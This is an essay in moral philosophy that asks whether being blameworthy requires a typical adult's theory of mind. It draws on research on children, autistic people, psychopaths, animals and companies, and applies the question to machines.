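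Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, defend adults' performance in Keysar's experiments. They compare the task to pointing out a dog in a busy park. A considerate speaker who can see only one dog, but suspects that her listener can see others, will say "the little terrier with the blue collar". Listeners rely on speakers to be this specific, so that they don't have to check every remark against the speaker's point of view. But the directors in Keysar's experiments read from a script, and Hawkins and colleagues found that their descriptions were less informative than listeners would expect. Listeners made fewer errors as they learned how unhelpful the director was. *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* goes further and argues that the apparent failures are successes.

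The criticism seems fair, and it may apply to the recorded Director as well. It doesn't explain why teenagers made more errors than adults who heard the same recording, unless adults are quicker to notice an unhelpful speaker. But it doesn't justify using adult reliability as a standard for moral agency. If Keysar and colleagues are right, typical adults are less reliable than the standard suggests. If Hawkins and colleagues are right, people sometimes ignore a speaker's perspective because they reasonably expect the speaker to be clear, so their errors are weak evidence of what they can do. Either way, no one would think an adult less responsible for slandering a neighbour because she had made errors in this task.

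It is also unclear how to measure a typical adult's ability. Apperly and colleagues cite a review of 273 studies that used 75 measures of theory of mind in adults. The measures often failed to correlate with each other, though this may be because many were unreliable. A newer test does better. Young adults from varied backgrounds wrote stories about social situations that mattered to them, and each author decided the correct interpretation of their story. When 2,612 adolescents and adults took the test, their scores on its nine items seemed to reflect a single ability. But people did better on stories by authors who resembled them, though resemblance affected the best scorers least.

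A machine's score on such a test could therefore depend on whose stories it had to interpret. Choosing a wide range of authors and requiring the machine to reach the average human score would give the strong reading a definite threshold, but nothing about blame justifies setting it there. Someone who scores well below average may still fully understand that his lie will hurt his sister.

### Jack, Cliff and the broken mirror

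Ben's father will probably want to know whether the window was an accident. Children only gradually come to care about this as much as adults do. The psychologist Jean Piaget found in the 1930s that young children thought it worse to make a large ink stain by accident than a tiny one on purpose, while older children thought the opposite.

For *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (2013), Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues told two stories to children aged four to eight. In one, Jack throws a ball at the box where it belongs but hits and breaks his mother's mirror. In the other, Cliff throws a ball at the mirror, but it lands in the box. A child who judges by results will condemn Jack and excuse Cliff, whereas a child who judges by intentions will do the reverse. As children get older, they rely more on intentions.

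A child can't excuse Jack without knowing what he was trying to do, but better theory of mind doesn't seem to explain the whole change. Cushman and colleagues found that intentions began to affect children's judgments of who was naughty before they affected judgments of who deserved punishment. If children were only getting better at working out what Jack wanted, both judgments should have changed together. Cushman and colleagues conclude that children also acquire a new concept of wrongness, which then shapes their views about punishment. A being could therefore understand Jack's mind well and still not judge him as an adult would.

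Jack simply missed, but other accidents happen because someone has a false belief. John, for example, may start the treadmill because he thinks the button is a light switch. To excuse him, a child has to understand that he believes something she knows is false. If she can't, she may reason that the button starts the treadmill and John pressed it, so he must have wanted Mary to fall.

In *The Accidental Transgressor*, Killen, Mulvey and colleagues (2011) studied 162 children aged about three and a half, five and a half, and seven and a half. The children did a false-belief task, judged a straightforward moral wrong, and judged a boy who did harm because of a false belief. Those who didn't understand false beliefs were more likely to think that the boy had bad intentions and should get into trouble. Children didn't usually credit him with good intentions until they were seven or eight. The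 study used only one false-belief story, and older children differ from younger ones in many ways besides theory of mind, so the results show a link but don't establish its cause.

Adults, too, judge partly by results. As Young and Saxe (2011) note, they judge intended harms more severely than accidents, and the law similarly distinguishes murder from manslaughter. But Cushman and colleagues describe two nannies who each thoughtlessly leave a baby in a locked car on a hot day. One baby survives because the car's vents happen to stay open, while the other dies because the vents close. People tend to think the nannies acted equally wrongly, but they would punish the second far more. Cushman and colleagues also report a 2007 brain-imaging study by Liane Young and others, in which judging accidental harms produced more activity in regions associated with mental conflict than judging intended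 harms did, whereas judging failed attempts produced no such sign of conflict. Adults seem to find it hard to excuse someone who has caused real damage, even when they know he meant none.

These studies test how people judge others, not whether anyone deserves blame. A girl who misjudges Jack might still break a mirror on purpose. But the two may be indirectly connected if, according to the address argument, a wrongdoer must be able to understand blame as a complaint about how little he cared in order to be blameable. A child who thinks Jack is naughty just because the mirror broke may think her own scolding is about the mirror too, and so miss its point. This wouldn't give a precise age at which children become blameable, though, because some studies with simpler stories have found that even three-year-olds take intentions into account.

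### Scolding, resentment and the law

Parents blame their children before the children can reliably judge what others think and feel. A mother whose four-year-old bites his brother may tell him it was unkind and expect him to say sorry. But she would be surprised if a neighbour resented the boy for it as though he were an adult.

The law also assigns responsibility before adulthood, though more cautiously. In England and Wales, criminal responsibility begins at ten. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's General Comment No. 24 (2019) encourages countries to set the minimum age at 14 or above. The Committee argues that abstract reasoning is still developing at 12 and 13, and that children of that age are unlikely to understand the impact of their actions or to follow criminal proceedings. Ten and 14 are both well above the six or seven years at which children begin to understand beliefs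 about beliefs, but below the age at which, if Dumontheil and colleagues are right, people become as good as adults at considering another person's view.

These ages are weak evidence about who deserves blame. A legislature has to choose one age for everybody, and it may raise that age because trials and prisons harm children, without thinking that every thirteen-year-old is innocent. But courts convict sixteen-year-olds, and a defender of the strong reading would have to say that none of them deserved it. The Committee's reasons don't support the strong reading either. Someone needs much less than an adult's skill at the Director task to understand that stealing a bicycle leaves its owner without it, and that she will mind.

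A defender could reply that people blame children only to train them. This seems largely right for toddlers. Strawson thought that parents of young children move gradually between the objective attitude and the ordinary one, and he described some of what they do as rehearsal. On this view, the mother of the four-year-old acts as if he were responsible so that he will become responsible. It might make sense to treat a machine similarly, since people could correct its behaviour without supposing that it deserved anything.

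The reply is much less convincing for Ben. When Anna hears what he told their father, she will resent him, but not to improve his character. Her resentment also seems justified whether or not it does him any good. If Ben had an illness that would kill him within the year, there would be little point in training him for adulthood. People might then be gentler with him, but his lie would be just as mean. If blaming him were only training, he wouldn't deserve blame once the training was pointless.

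### Responsibility by degrees

Defenders could instead accept that Ben deserves blame, but less than an adult would. Responsibility would then grow with theory of mind, and only someone with an adult's theory of mind would be fully responsible. This is more plausible than exempting everyone under nineteen, but it changes the requirement, because a machine could then be a moral agent and deserve some blame while understanding minds no better than Ben does.

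A defender of the revised version must also show that theory of mind is what makes the difference. Adults also have more experience of consequences, more practice at controlling their tempers, and more freedom to walk away from bad company, and any of these might explain why Ben deserves less blame than an adult. To isolate theory of mind, we have to compare people who are alike in these other ways. Suppose two such fifteen-year-olds steal the same amount from their grandmother, both knowing that she would mind and that she trusts them. One is unusually perceptive about other people, and the other often misses hints and misreads faces. It is hard to see why the perceptive one should deserve more blame.

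Perceptiveness does matter for subtler wrongs. If both of them read out a friend's love letter at a party, the one who misses hints might have at least a partial excuse for humiliating the friend, but he has no excuse for the theft. Theory of mind can therefore affect how much blame people deserve for particular acts, but it doesn't set a single level of responsibility for everything they do.

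## Autistic adults and psychopaths: what "developmentally normal" adds

Ben will probably have an adult's theory of mind in ten years, so a defender of the requirement can treat him as on the way to full responsibility. The defender can't say that about a forty-year-old whose theory of mind has always differed from most people's. If some such people are fully responsible for their actions, the requirement should not include the word "normal". Philosophers have argued mostly about autistic people, whom many psychologists have described as poor at understanding other minds, and psychopaths, who seem to understand others well enough to manipulate them but don't care what happens to them.

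### Sally's marble

Autism is a developmental condition that involves differences in social interaction and communication, often with intense, narrow interests. Autistic people vary so much that few statements are true of all of them. The first evidence that they have an impaired theory of mind came from Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith's *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985). The experimenter used two dolls to act out a version of the Maxi story. Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box while Sally is away, and the child is asked where Sally will look for it. Of 27 non-autistic preschoolers, 23 answered correctly in both trials, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Only 4 of 20 autistic children did, although their average age was nearly twelve. Every child remembered where the marble had been and knew where it was now, so poor memory doesn't explain the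 difference.

Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children as a group fail to use a theory of mind, but they thought the four who passed might have one. Later writers were less careful. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, quote a reference book that says autistic people cannot imagine "even that others are thinking". They also list several works in which Baron-Cohen described "mindblindness" as universal among autistic people.

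Many autistic children and adults pass these tests, and deaf children, blind children and children with language impairments are also more likely than others to fail them. Gernsbacher and Yergeau point out that the tests rely heavily on language, and that in one study vocabulary predicted nearly three quarters of the variation in false-belief scores. But language can't fully explain the results from 1985. Nearly all the children with Down's syndrome passed, even though their average verbal mental age was just under three, compared with about five and a half for the autistic children.

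A better objection is that other researchers have often failed to reproduce the early findings. In one early study, children had to put pictures in order to tell a story, such as one in which a girl puts down her teddy bear to smell a flower and turns round to find it gone. Autistic children scored about 1.7 standard deviations below non-autistic children, a huge gap. Four other teams repeated the study, and their pooled results show almost no gap. Early studies of a harder test, the Strange Stories, also found a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations, but later studies found one of only about 0.2. The margin of error around that smaller figure includes both zero and a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. So the later studies are good evidence that the early ones overestimated the gap, but weaker evidence that there is no average difference.

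Like many adult measures of theory of mind, the Strange Stories also correlate weakly with other tests. Across 27 samples, Strange Stories scores had almost no correlation (0.09, where 1 is perfect) with scores on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

Some psychologists think autistic adults pass the simpler tests by compensating. According to *Why (and how) should we study the interplay*, they probably use verbal strategies, and their difficulties show up on more advanced tests. Gernsbacher and Yergeau find this implausible, because autistic people have more trouble with communication on average and so seem unlikely to rely on language more than others do. For questions about blame, it may not matter who is right. If a woman works out by slow, explicit reasoning that her friend is embarrassed, she still knows it, and she has no better excuse for mocking him than someone who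 saw it at once. Only the mechanism standard could count her reasoning as a failure, and it is hard to see why her way of reaching the truth should reduce her blame for ignoring it.

Test scores also poorly reflect everyday social difficulties. *Judging meaning* reports that autistic and non-autistic adults differed only slightly on most of its tests, although autistic people can have substantial difficulties in daily social life. In 2012 the autistic sociologist Damian Milton proposed an explanation, the double empathy problem. He argued that misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people is mutual, because each has trouble understanding someone whose experience is so different. *Unique models of embodied cognition and eco-social niches* describes a similar recent shift in research towards treating autism as a matter of how well people are attuned to each other, rather than as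 one person's problem.

If Milton is right, a "normal" theory of mind is partly the ability to understand the majority. A non-autistic man who constantly misreads his autistic colleagues may still get a normal score on a theory of mind test, because people like him wrote it. This fits the finding that adults interpret stories better when the author resembles them. It doesn't show that all differences between people come from such mismatches, but it makes the typical adult a strange standard for everyone else.

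### Judging accidents

Harder tests might reveal a difference that matters morally. In *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism* (Moran, Young and colleagues, 2011), 13 autistic adults with an average IQ of 120 did about as well as a non-autistic group on short false-belief stories. The same autistic adults and 15 new non-autistic participants then read stories in which someone expected either to cause a death or to do no harm, and a death either did or didn't follow. In one story, a person in a chemical factory believes a white powder is sugar.

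Autistic and non-autistic participants gave similar ratings to intentional harm, failed attempts and harmless acts, but the autistic group judged accidental harm less permissible. Non-autistic participants rated accidents as clearly more permissible than failed attempts, whereas the autistic group didn't reliably distinguish them. Moran and colleagues think the autistic adults gave too little weight to the person's innocent belief, and describe this as a deficit in theory of mind.

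The study was small, but *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* cites several others in which autistic people judged accidents more harshly, and one that may be an exception. It is less clear that theory of mind is the reason. In *Emotional descriptions increase accidental harm punishment and its cortico-limbic signatures*, autistic adults punished accidents more severely when the description was gruesome than when it was plain. Non-autistic adults punished more severely after a gruesome description only if the harm was intentional. The wording didn't change what anyone in the story believed, so the autistic participants may have understood that the person believed they were doing no harm, but given more weight to their own strong feelings about the injury.

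Calling the harsher judgments a deficit also assumes that the non-autistic ratings are correct. Moran and colleagues say that the task has no truly correct answers, and that non-autistic people differ over how much to blame someone for an accident. It is reasonable to think that someone who mistakes poison for sugar in a chemical factory should have been more careful. *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* (Dempsey, Moore and colleagues, 2022), a study designed with autistic people, describes autistic moral thinking as different rather than deficient.

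Judging others harshly doesn't exempt anyone from blame. Suppose a man thinks that killing someone by accident is nearly as bad as trying to kill them. If he poisoned his neighbour on purpose, that view wouldn't excuse him, because he would have known that he was about to kill someone and that it was wrong.

### Patty, Tammy and the teacher's permission

Children who fail false-belief tasks may still have this basic knowledge of right and wrong. Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia (2006), in *Transgressors, victims, and cry babies*, tested 19 autistic children aged 7 to 16, only one of whom passed two standard false-belief tasks. Some heard that Patty hit Sarah for picking the stuffed bear that Patty wanted. Others heard that Patty shared her sweets with Sarah, who had none. The autistic children's judgments resembled those of non-autistic four- and five-year-olds. They thought the hitting was bad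 and deserved punishment, and the sharing was good and deserved a reward. Their scores on the false-belief tasks didn't predict these judgments.

To test whether the children were just reacting to a character's distress, Leslie and colleagues told 17 of them about James, who wants to eat Tammy's cookie as well as his own and bursts into tears when she eats hers. The children mostly thought that Tammy had done nothing wrong, so they weren't just reacting to his crying. They also heard about a girl who pulls another girl's hair and a boy who wears pyjamas to school. When the experimenter asked what would happen if the teacher allowed these things, they still judged the hair-pulling bad on balance, but not the pyjamas.

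Leslie and colleagues used few stories and didn't formally assess how autism affected each child. They avoided stories in which someone's intentions were in doubt, and they note that a child needs some theory of mind to understand what lying is. So although their results suggest that a child can understand why hitting is wrong without understanding false beliefs, they don't show that moral judgment in general is independent of theory of mind.

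This is awkward for the middle reading. Suppose a twelve-year-old who fails the false-belief tasks hits Sarah to get the bear, knowing that it will hurt her and that it is wrong. It seems fair to blame him a little, even if he couldn't understand a complaint about what Sarah believes he thinks of her. Defenders of the middle reading can reply that blaming him is only a way to train him. That reply is more plausible here than it was for Ben, because the boy understands less of what other people's resentment means. The case supports the weak reading without ruling out the middle one.

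### Empathy, rules and excuses

Some philosophers have nevertheless doubted that autistic adults are full moral agents. *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (Critical Neurodiversity, 2020), by an autistic author, sets out their argument to dispute it. The argument is that autistic people have an empathy deficit and moral agency requires empathy, so their moral agency is deficient. The paper attributes a version of this to Deborah Barnbaum's book *The Ethics of Autism* and explains that the empathy in question is mainly theory of mind. The evidence against a universal deficit undermines the first premise, since it could support at most a claim about some autistic people.

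The philosopher Jeanette Kennett attacked the second premise in 2002. She compared autistic people with psychopaths and argued that difficulty with empathy can't be what makes psychopaths amoral, because many autistic people who have that difficulty are deeply conscientious. In her view, psychopaths lack something closer to what Kant called reverence for reason. Someone who has it wants to do what there is good reason to do, so she can treat another person's interests as a reason even when she doesn't share his feelings. Victoria McGeer replied that reasoning alone wouldn't make anyone care about doing right. She suggested that some autistic people's moral concern comes from a strong emotional attachment to order. If so, Kennett was wrong about the source of that concern. Both philosophers agree, though, that moral agency doesn't depend on typical empathy.

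David Shoemaker is less accommodating. *Autism and Moral Responsibility* (Richman, 2017) quotes his suggestion that "high-functioning" autistic people may care less about others' interests than about "their need to abide by whatever rules they have been taught". Shoemaker also thinks that holding someone accountable means demanding an emotional change of heart, which he doubts autistic people can undergo. Richman takes this view to imply that autistic people are exempt from all responsibility.

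Leslie and colleagues' results count against the idea that autistic people only follow rules. A child who cared only about rules would not object to hair-pulling once the teacher allowed it, yet the autistic children still tended to condemn it. The teacher's permission did make them more lenient, but only about as much as it did the non-autistic four-year-olds. Many adults, autistic or not, also follow rules out of habit. If a non-autistic man pays his taxes only because his parents taught him to, people still blame him when he cheats.

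Richman's own view rests on reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons, including moral ones, and to act on them. He focuses on executive functions, such as switching attention and holding new information in mind, because some researchers think these explain autism better than theory of mind does. He describes several ways someone can fail to respond to a reason without being at fault. She may not notice that her friend is sad, may notice but not see that she could help, or may want to help but be unable to choose how. In his most extreme example, a woman has time for only one trip into a burning house and saves her comic collection instead of checking that her family is safe. He thinks she would not be blameworthy if an intense interest in comics left her unable to see what mattered more.

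Richman concludes that autism may give people excuses more often but will rarely exempt them from moral responsibility. Anyone can have the same excuses when tired, stressed or lonely. He sets aside people with profound impairments, and his claim that autistic people rarely show a psychopath's indifference rests on evidence he calls anecdotal. But his distinction between excuses and exemptions is convincing even if the difficulty comes from theory of mind rather than executive function.

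Suppose Ruth, an autistic accountant, often can't tell from people's faces how they feel, though many autistic people can. She spends twenty minutes telling a colleague, Tom, about pension rules without noticing that he is close to tears. She has an excuse, at least until he tells her he wants to be alone. The next week she makes an expensive mistake and changes the records so that their manager will think Tom made it. She knows he will lose his job and that he will mind. Her difficulty with faces has nothing to do with what she did to him, so she deserves as much blame as anyone else would.

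Ruth is a counterexample to the strong reading if her difficulty puts her below the range of a typical adult. She isn't a counterexample to the middle reading, because she could not have framed Tom without understanding false beliefs. Exempting her would also be insulting. Richman observes that excusing an adult can be kind but can also mean treating them like a child. He thinks autistic adults generally want to be held accountable, except where autism has left them unaware of a relevant reason. Some autistic adults have suggested that individual responsibility plans, like the individual education plans that schools write, could help identify these cases.

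### People who understand and don't care

Psychopaths show the opposite combination. In *Moral Responsibility and the Psychopath*, Baxter describes people who see others merely as obstacles or tools and can't be argued into understanding why anyone else's needs should concern them. A psychopath can be law-abiding, since the standard diagnostic checklist doesn't require a criminal record.

Anyone who lies and manipulates successfully needs a fair grasp of other people's beliefs, and psychopaths often do well on tests that ask directly what someone thinks. But they may be less inclined to consider other people's views without being asked. In a 2018 study, Lindsay Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers showed prisoners a cartoon figure in a room with dots on the walls. Most people take longer to say how many dots they can see if the figure can see a different number, apparently because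 they register its view without trying to. Prisoners with strong psychopathic traits didn't show this effect, but they performed much like the others when the task was to report what the figure saw. The less the figure's view affected a prisoner, the more assault charges he tended to have.

Some psychologists doubt that this task measures theory of mind, because an arrow pointing at the dots can have a similar effect. If it does, a defender of the strong reading might say that psychopaths are exempt because they lack a normal adult's automatic awareness of other minds. But a man who can consider his victim's view whenever it suits him has the ability, and failing to use it doesn't excuse him. Moran and colleagues also cite an experiment in which autistic adults correctly said what a person with a false belief would do, but didn't move their eyes in anticipation as other people did. A rule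 that only automatic understanding counts might therefore exempt a conscientious autistic woman who has to make an effort to think about others, as well as a psychopath who could make that effort but doesn't.

Philosophers who argue that psychopaths are exempt usually give a different reason. Baxter argues that people aren't responsible for failing to act on reasons they can't recognise as reasons, and that psychopaths can't recognise reasons that come from other people's interests. He attributes this to emotional deficits that leave them unable to see others as valuable. Under the law, however, psychopaths are mostly held responsible. They usually can't plead insanity, and a court may even treat their lack of remorse as grounds for a harsher sentence. Baxter suspects that courts interpret the law this way more out of expediency than clear thinking, though he admits he has trouble telling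 what his own intuitions about psychopaths are.

*Psychopaths and Symmetry* (Talbert 2021) describes Gary Watson's middle position. Watson thinks that psychopaths really are cruel, because they can reflect on the pain they cause and wholeheartedly endorse it. Their cruelty is attributable to them, meaning that it expresses what they are like. But he denies that they are accountable for it, because they can't take part in the mutual recognition that would make sense of addressing moral demands to them. This is a version of the address argument in which understanding the demand isn't enough, since a psychopath can know exactly what his victim believes about his attitude to her and still see no reason to change it.

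Dana Nelkin goes further and denies that psychopaths are cruel. She uses Watson's example of Psychlops, a simple creature that can judge only whether something is tasty and how to get it. When Psychlops eats a man, it gives his life no weight, but it is ferocious rather than malicious. Nelkin thinks psychopaths likewise lack respect for others without disrespecting them. She also argues that a psychopath who happens to enjoy making people happy isn't kind, because he does nothing for anyone else's sake, and that by the same reasoning a psychopath who enjoys causing pain isn't cruel.

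Talbert thinks psychopaths deserve blame and resentment. Unlike Psychlops, they live among other people, weigh reasons and sometimes oppose a person's interests precisely because they are that person's. He asks us to imagine two people who each injure you to get what they want, knowing that it will hurt and not stopping to ask whether it is justified. One could have recognised that it was wrong, but the other, a psychopath, could not. Talbert doesn't think the first person's unused ability makes that person the only one open to resentment. He also argues that Nelkin's reasoning would prove too much, because it suggests that wrongdoers deserve blame only if they actually understand the moral considerations against what they do.

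His two critics make a good case that the psychopath's act has an ugly meaning for his victim, but they don't settle whether it is fair to blame him for it. People usually care whether a wrongdoer could have done better, which depends on whether he had an ability he didn't use. It is hard to be sure that real psychopaths lack that ability. Someone who complains bitterly when others cheat him seems to have some idea that a person's interests can give others reasons to act, even if he applies it only to his own interests.

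More important for the requirement, neither side thinks the answer depends on how accurately psychopaths read minds. Talbert argues that they can be blamed because they can weigh reasons and know that they are causing pain. Baxter would exempt them because they can't value other people, and better mindreading wouldn't change that. Moran and colleagues mention patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe who thought it permissible to try to harm someone and fail. These patients seemed to understand that the would-be attacker meant harm but didn't respond to it emotionally. A more accurate theory of mind would not have changed their answer, and it might not make a psychopath, or a machine like one, care about his victims.

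### Who sets the standard

If the strong reading applies to everyone, it exempts Ruth from blame for framing Tom, while an observant psychopath may still be open to blame. Defenders could exempt the psychopath by also requiring moral concern, but to hold Ruth responsible they would have to lower the standard for theory of mind.

Some recent critics object to any test of responsibility modelled on a typical adult. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025), the script of a conference talk, uses Stephanie Jenkins's term "capacities criterion" for the assumption that responsibility requires abilities found only or mainly in neurotypical adults, meaning those without autism or other neurological differences. The talk traces the assumption to Strawson, who exempted young children and people with various mental disorders. It quotes Shelley Tremain's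 charge that he draws the boundaries of morality by excluding disabled people, and August Gorman's complaint that his view encourages a dehumanising pity. Jules Holroyd argues that many of Strawson's followers will find it hard to explain how a community's practices could be unjust, because they think those practices determine who is responsible.

These critics are right that being typical has no moral importance in itself. Philosophers have also discussed autistic people for decades while seldom asking them about their own agency. But the talk considers replacing tests of ability with the view that responsibility comes from relationships, and it mentions traditions in which animals and rivers are responsible too. Dropping those tests would remove a valuable protection against unfair blame. Someone who couldn't have known that she was hurting anyone can fairly object if others resent her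 for it, however close their relationship with her. One can keep that protection by asking what a person needed to understand about her own act, without comparing her to a typical adult.

### A rule for machines alone

A defender could keep the strong reading for machines and judge people by a lower standard. This would avoid exempting Ruth, but a machine that understood minds exactly as well as she does would then be exempt if it framed Tom, only because it is a machine. Several reasons for this double standard deserve consideration.

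One is that people need a wide margin of safety before they trust a machine that deals with millions of people. This is a good reason to set a high standard for using such a machine, just as hospitals demand more of surgeons than of other staff. But a surgeon who falls below the standard isn't exempt from blame, and if anything, people blame her for operating. A high standard for moral agency would oddly excuse the machines that understood people least.

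A more promising reason is that humans can make up for a weak theory of mind in other ways. Ruth may miss the signs that Tom is upset, but she knows from her own life what it is like to lose something that matters. A machine might have no such experience and would have to rely entirely on its model of other people, so perhaps that model should be as good as a typical adult's. But a more accurate model might not make up for the missing experience. If the machine can't understand why losing a job is bad for Tom, it may fail the weak reading, however well it predicts what he will do. If it does understand this, for instance because people have told it and it can apply what they said to new cases, it has what it needs to know about framing him, even if it misses some signs of boredom on his face.

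If we doubt that a machine understands what it says about guilt, that is a reason to ask for more evidence that it does, rather than to require greater ability. A higher score on the same test may not be better evidence, because the machine could have learned the answers. It would be more useful to test whether the machine still recognises a betrayal when the story, culture and wording are all unfamiliar. A machine could pass that test and still be much worse than most adults at noticing sarcasm.

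The best defence of the double standard is that mistakes about humans do more harm. Wrongly exempting an autistic woman denies her a place among adults, and disabled people have often suffered from such mistakes. A machine that doesn't mind how people regard it would lose nothing if they wrongly exempted it. So when people are unsure, they have good reason to presume that a human adult is responsible but not to presume that a machine is. This doesn't justify different conditions for deserving blame. If people became certain that a machine understood Tom as well as Ruth did and had deliberately framed him, they would no longer need a presumption. Anyone who still wanted to blame only Ruth would have to point to something other than theory of mind, such as her ability to care what happened to him.

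## Animals and companies: agents without a human mind of their own

Many dogs seem to care what happens to people, and some animals may even understand a little of what others see, want or believe. Yet few people think that a dog deserves blame for biting the postman. People often blame companies, though a company has no mind apart from the minds of its employees. If both practices are right, some theory of mind isn't enough to make an animal a moral agent. This is consistent with requiring moral agents to have an adult human's theory of mind, since the requirement states only a necessary condition. Companies are a stronger challenge to the requirement, because if a company can deserve blame without a theory of mind of its own, perhaps a machine can too.

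### Higgins and the crying woman

The philosopher Mark Rowlands distinguishes moral subjects from moral agents, which lets him describe animals as good or bad without holding them responsible. A moral subject sometimes acts from moral motives, and a moral agent is a moral subject that others can also hold responsible for what it does. In *Morality without mindreading*, Monsó gives the example of a child who bullies others. His behaviour is morally bad even if he understands too little to deserve blame for it.

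Monsó argues that a moral subject needs no theory of mind, which she calls mindreading. She counts helpful behavior as moral only if it has a moral motive. Ants will free a nestmate from a snare, for example, but probably only because the nestmate gives off a chemical signal. Monsó invents a character called Higgins to show how simple a moral motive can be.

Higgins, who might be a dog, sees Jane crying. He becomes sad about her crying and feels an urge to comfort her as part of that sadness, but he has no idea that she is feeling anything. Monsó calls this minimal moral empathy and defines it by four conditions. The creature must be able to detect distress behaviour in others, and a reliable mechanism must make it catch their distress. The resulting emotion must be about the other's behaviour and must include an urge to comfort them.

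She thinks this emotion is moral because it tracks the proposition that this creature's distress is bad. Higgins can't think that thought, but his sadness is appropriate only if the thought is true. If Jane is just crying at a sad film, his sadness is misguided. The noise of a vacuum cleaner may distress him too, but that reaction isn't moral, because the noise has no moral importance. Crying, however, is a fairly reliable sign of something that is morally important.

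The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks that helping others for their own sake requires mindreading. Someone who merely caught Jane's distress could relieve their own distress as easily by walking away as by helping her, whereas someone who understood that she was suffering would still be troubled after leaving the room. Monsó answers that Higgins could still be troubled too, because his sadness is about Jane's behaviour, which he can remember after he leaves. Understanding that others are suffering doesn't guarantee help either, since people sometimes change the channel during a terrible news story so that it won't spoil their dinner. Nichols also points out that people lose the urge to help once they know that the signs of distress are superficial, but Monsó replies that only a mindreader could know that.

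Monsó's reply seems right, but it means that a toy that whimpered convincingly would move Higgins as much as Jane does. This matters more for blame than for kindness. A dog that was Higgins's opposite would enjoy whimpering and bite other dogs to hear it. By Monsó's reasoning, this dog seems to have a morally bad motive without any mindreading. That would be a problem for the ill-will argument, which assumes that no one can show ill will without representing how things go for the victim. But if the toy would please the dog just as well, the dog just wants to hear the sound. Its victims have reason to avoid it, but it doesn't bear them the kind of ill will that people resent.

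Monsó takes no position on whether any real animal has minimal moral empathy. She also doesn't think Higgins would deserve praise, so he isn't a counterexample to the requirement.

### Responsibility without moral judgement

Florian Cova goes further than Monsó and argues that animals could be responsible for what they do without being able to judge right and wrong. He describes a man who has had a bad day and smashes the window of a parked car without considering whether this is wrong. The man is plainly responsible. Monsó answers that the man could have considered it, and that this may be why people blame him. If a severe disability had left him unable to understand that it was wrong, blaming him would seem misplaced.

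Cova accepts that punishing a being is legitimate only if it understands why it is being punished, so he thinks an agent incapable of moral judgement could be responsible but not open to punishment. Monsó finds this odd, because whatever makes it illegitimate to punish someone would also seem to make him less than fully responsible. Monsó dismisses the position too quickly, since Nailer defends blaming basic moral agents but not punishing them. Still, Cova's car example doesn't show that there are responsible agents incapable of moral judgement, because the man in it can judge right and wrong.

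Even Cova thinks that acting for good reasons takes "a bit of theory of mind". On his account, someone who helps Jane for good reasons must understand that she has interests and value them for their own sake. This is close to the weak reading. Monsó objects that valuing Jane's interests looks like judging that they are good, so Cova's account still requires moral judgement.

Monsó aims to separate morality from mindreading, but she concedes that moral agency almost certainly requires moral judgement, and she finds it plausible that moral judgement requires mindreading. Together these claims would give the theory-of-mind requirement some support, though it is limited. The psychological studies she cites show that people use mindreading when they judge others, but she points out that what humans do doesn't settle what is necessary. The autistic children whom Leslie and colleagues tested also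 judged hitting to be wrong, although nearly all of them had failed false-belief tasks. Judging hitting to be wrong therefore doesn't seem to require beliefs about beliefs, though it may require knowing that hitting hurts.

### King Kong and the haystacks

Some animals may have more theory of mind than Higgins. Great apes can tell deliberate acts from accidents and work out what others want, according to *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, but for many years they failed false-belief tests. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) tried a method that psychologists had developed for infants, which measures where the participant looks. They tested 41 bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans with an infrared eye tracker.

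In one set of videos shown to apes, a person in a King Kong suit hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. Two practice scenes show the man fetching a stick and striking the haystack where King Kong is. In the test scene, King Kong hides in one haystack, moves to the other and runs off. The man is behind a door when King Kong runs off, and in the version shown to about half the apes, he also misses the move between haystacks. He then comes back with his stick and walks towards the gap between the haystacks. An ape that understands his mistake should look at the haystack where he last saw King Kong. In a second experiment, King Kong steals a stone from the man and hides it in one of two boxes.

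Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at the one where the man should expect King Kong, but this was only a trend. When Krupenye and colleagues showed the same apes the haystack videos again, the split was 19 to 12, which could easily be chance (p = 0.28). The two rounds were significant only when combined (p = 0.039). With the boxes, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the correct one. The evidence is stronger when both experiments are taken together, although Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, notes that about a quarter of the apes looked at neither place. He considers the combined result for the other 29 statistically reliable. The man's movements probably didn't give the answer away, since twelve people who saw only his approach couldn't tell which side he would choose.

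The dispute is mainly about what the apes' looks mean. Bugnyar points out that an ape could succeed by learning the rule that agents search for things where they last saw them, without any idea of belief. The same objection applies to infants who pass similar tests. Krupenye and colleagues answer that such rules can't explain why apes do so well in other experiments on theory of mind. Bugnyar thinks this is a hypothesis that still needs testing. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) offer further evidence that apes use their own experience to predict what someone with a false belief will do. But they say it is still controversial whether any animal has a theory of mind.

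Even if apes do understand false beliefs, they meet only part of what the middle reading requires. An ape that knows where a man thinks King Kong is hiding may still not realize that a keeper it has bitten thinks it didn't care about hurting him. So a defender of the middle reading can explain why people don't blame apes. But a simpler explanation is that nobody can give an ape a moral reason not to bite, or ask it to justify itself afterwards. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List excludes animals from responsibility on these grounds. He thinks animals may pursue goals intelligently but can't judge whether their choices are right.

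### How a company makes up its mind

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä think that groups such as companies, which can give reasons, are a better comparison for robots than animals are when the question is moral agency. Groups have the rationality of adult humans without their feelings, while animals share those feelings but lack much of the rationality.

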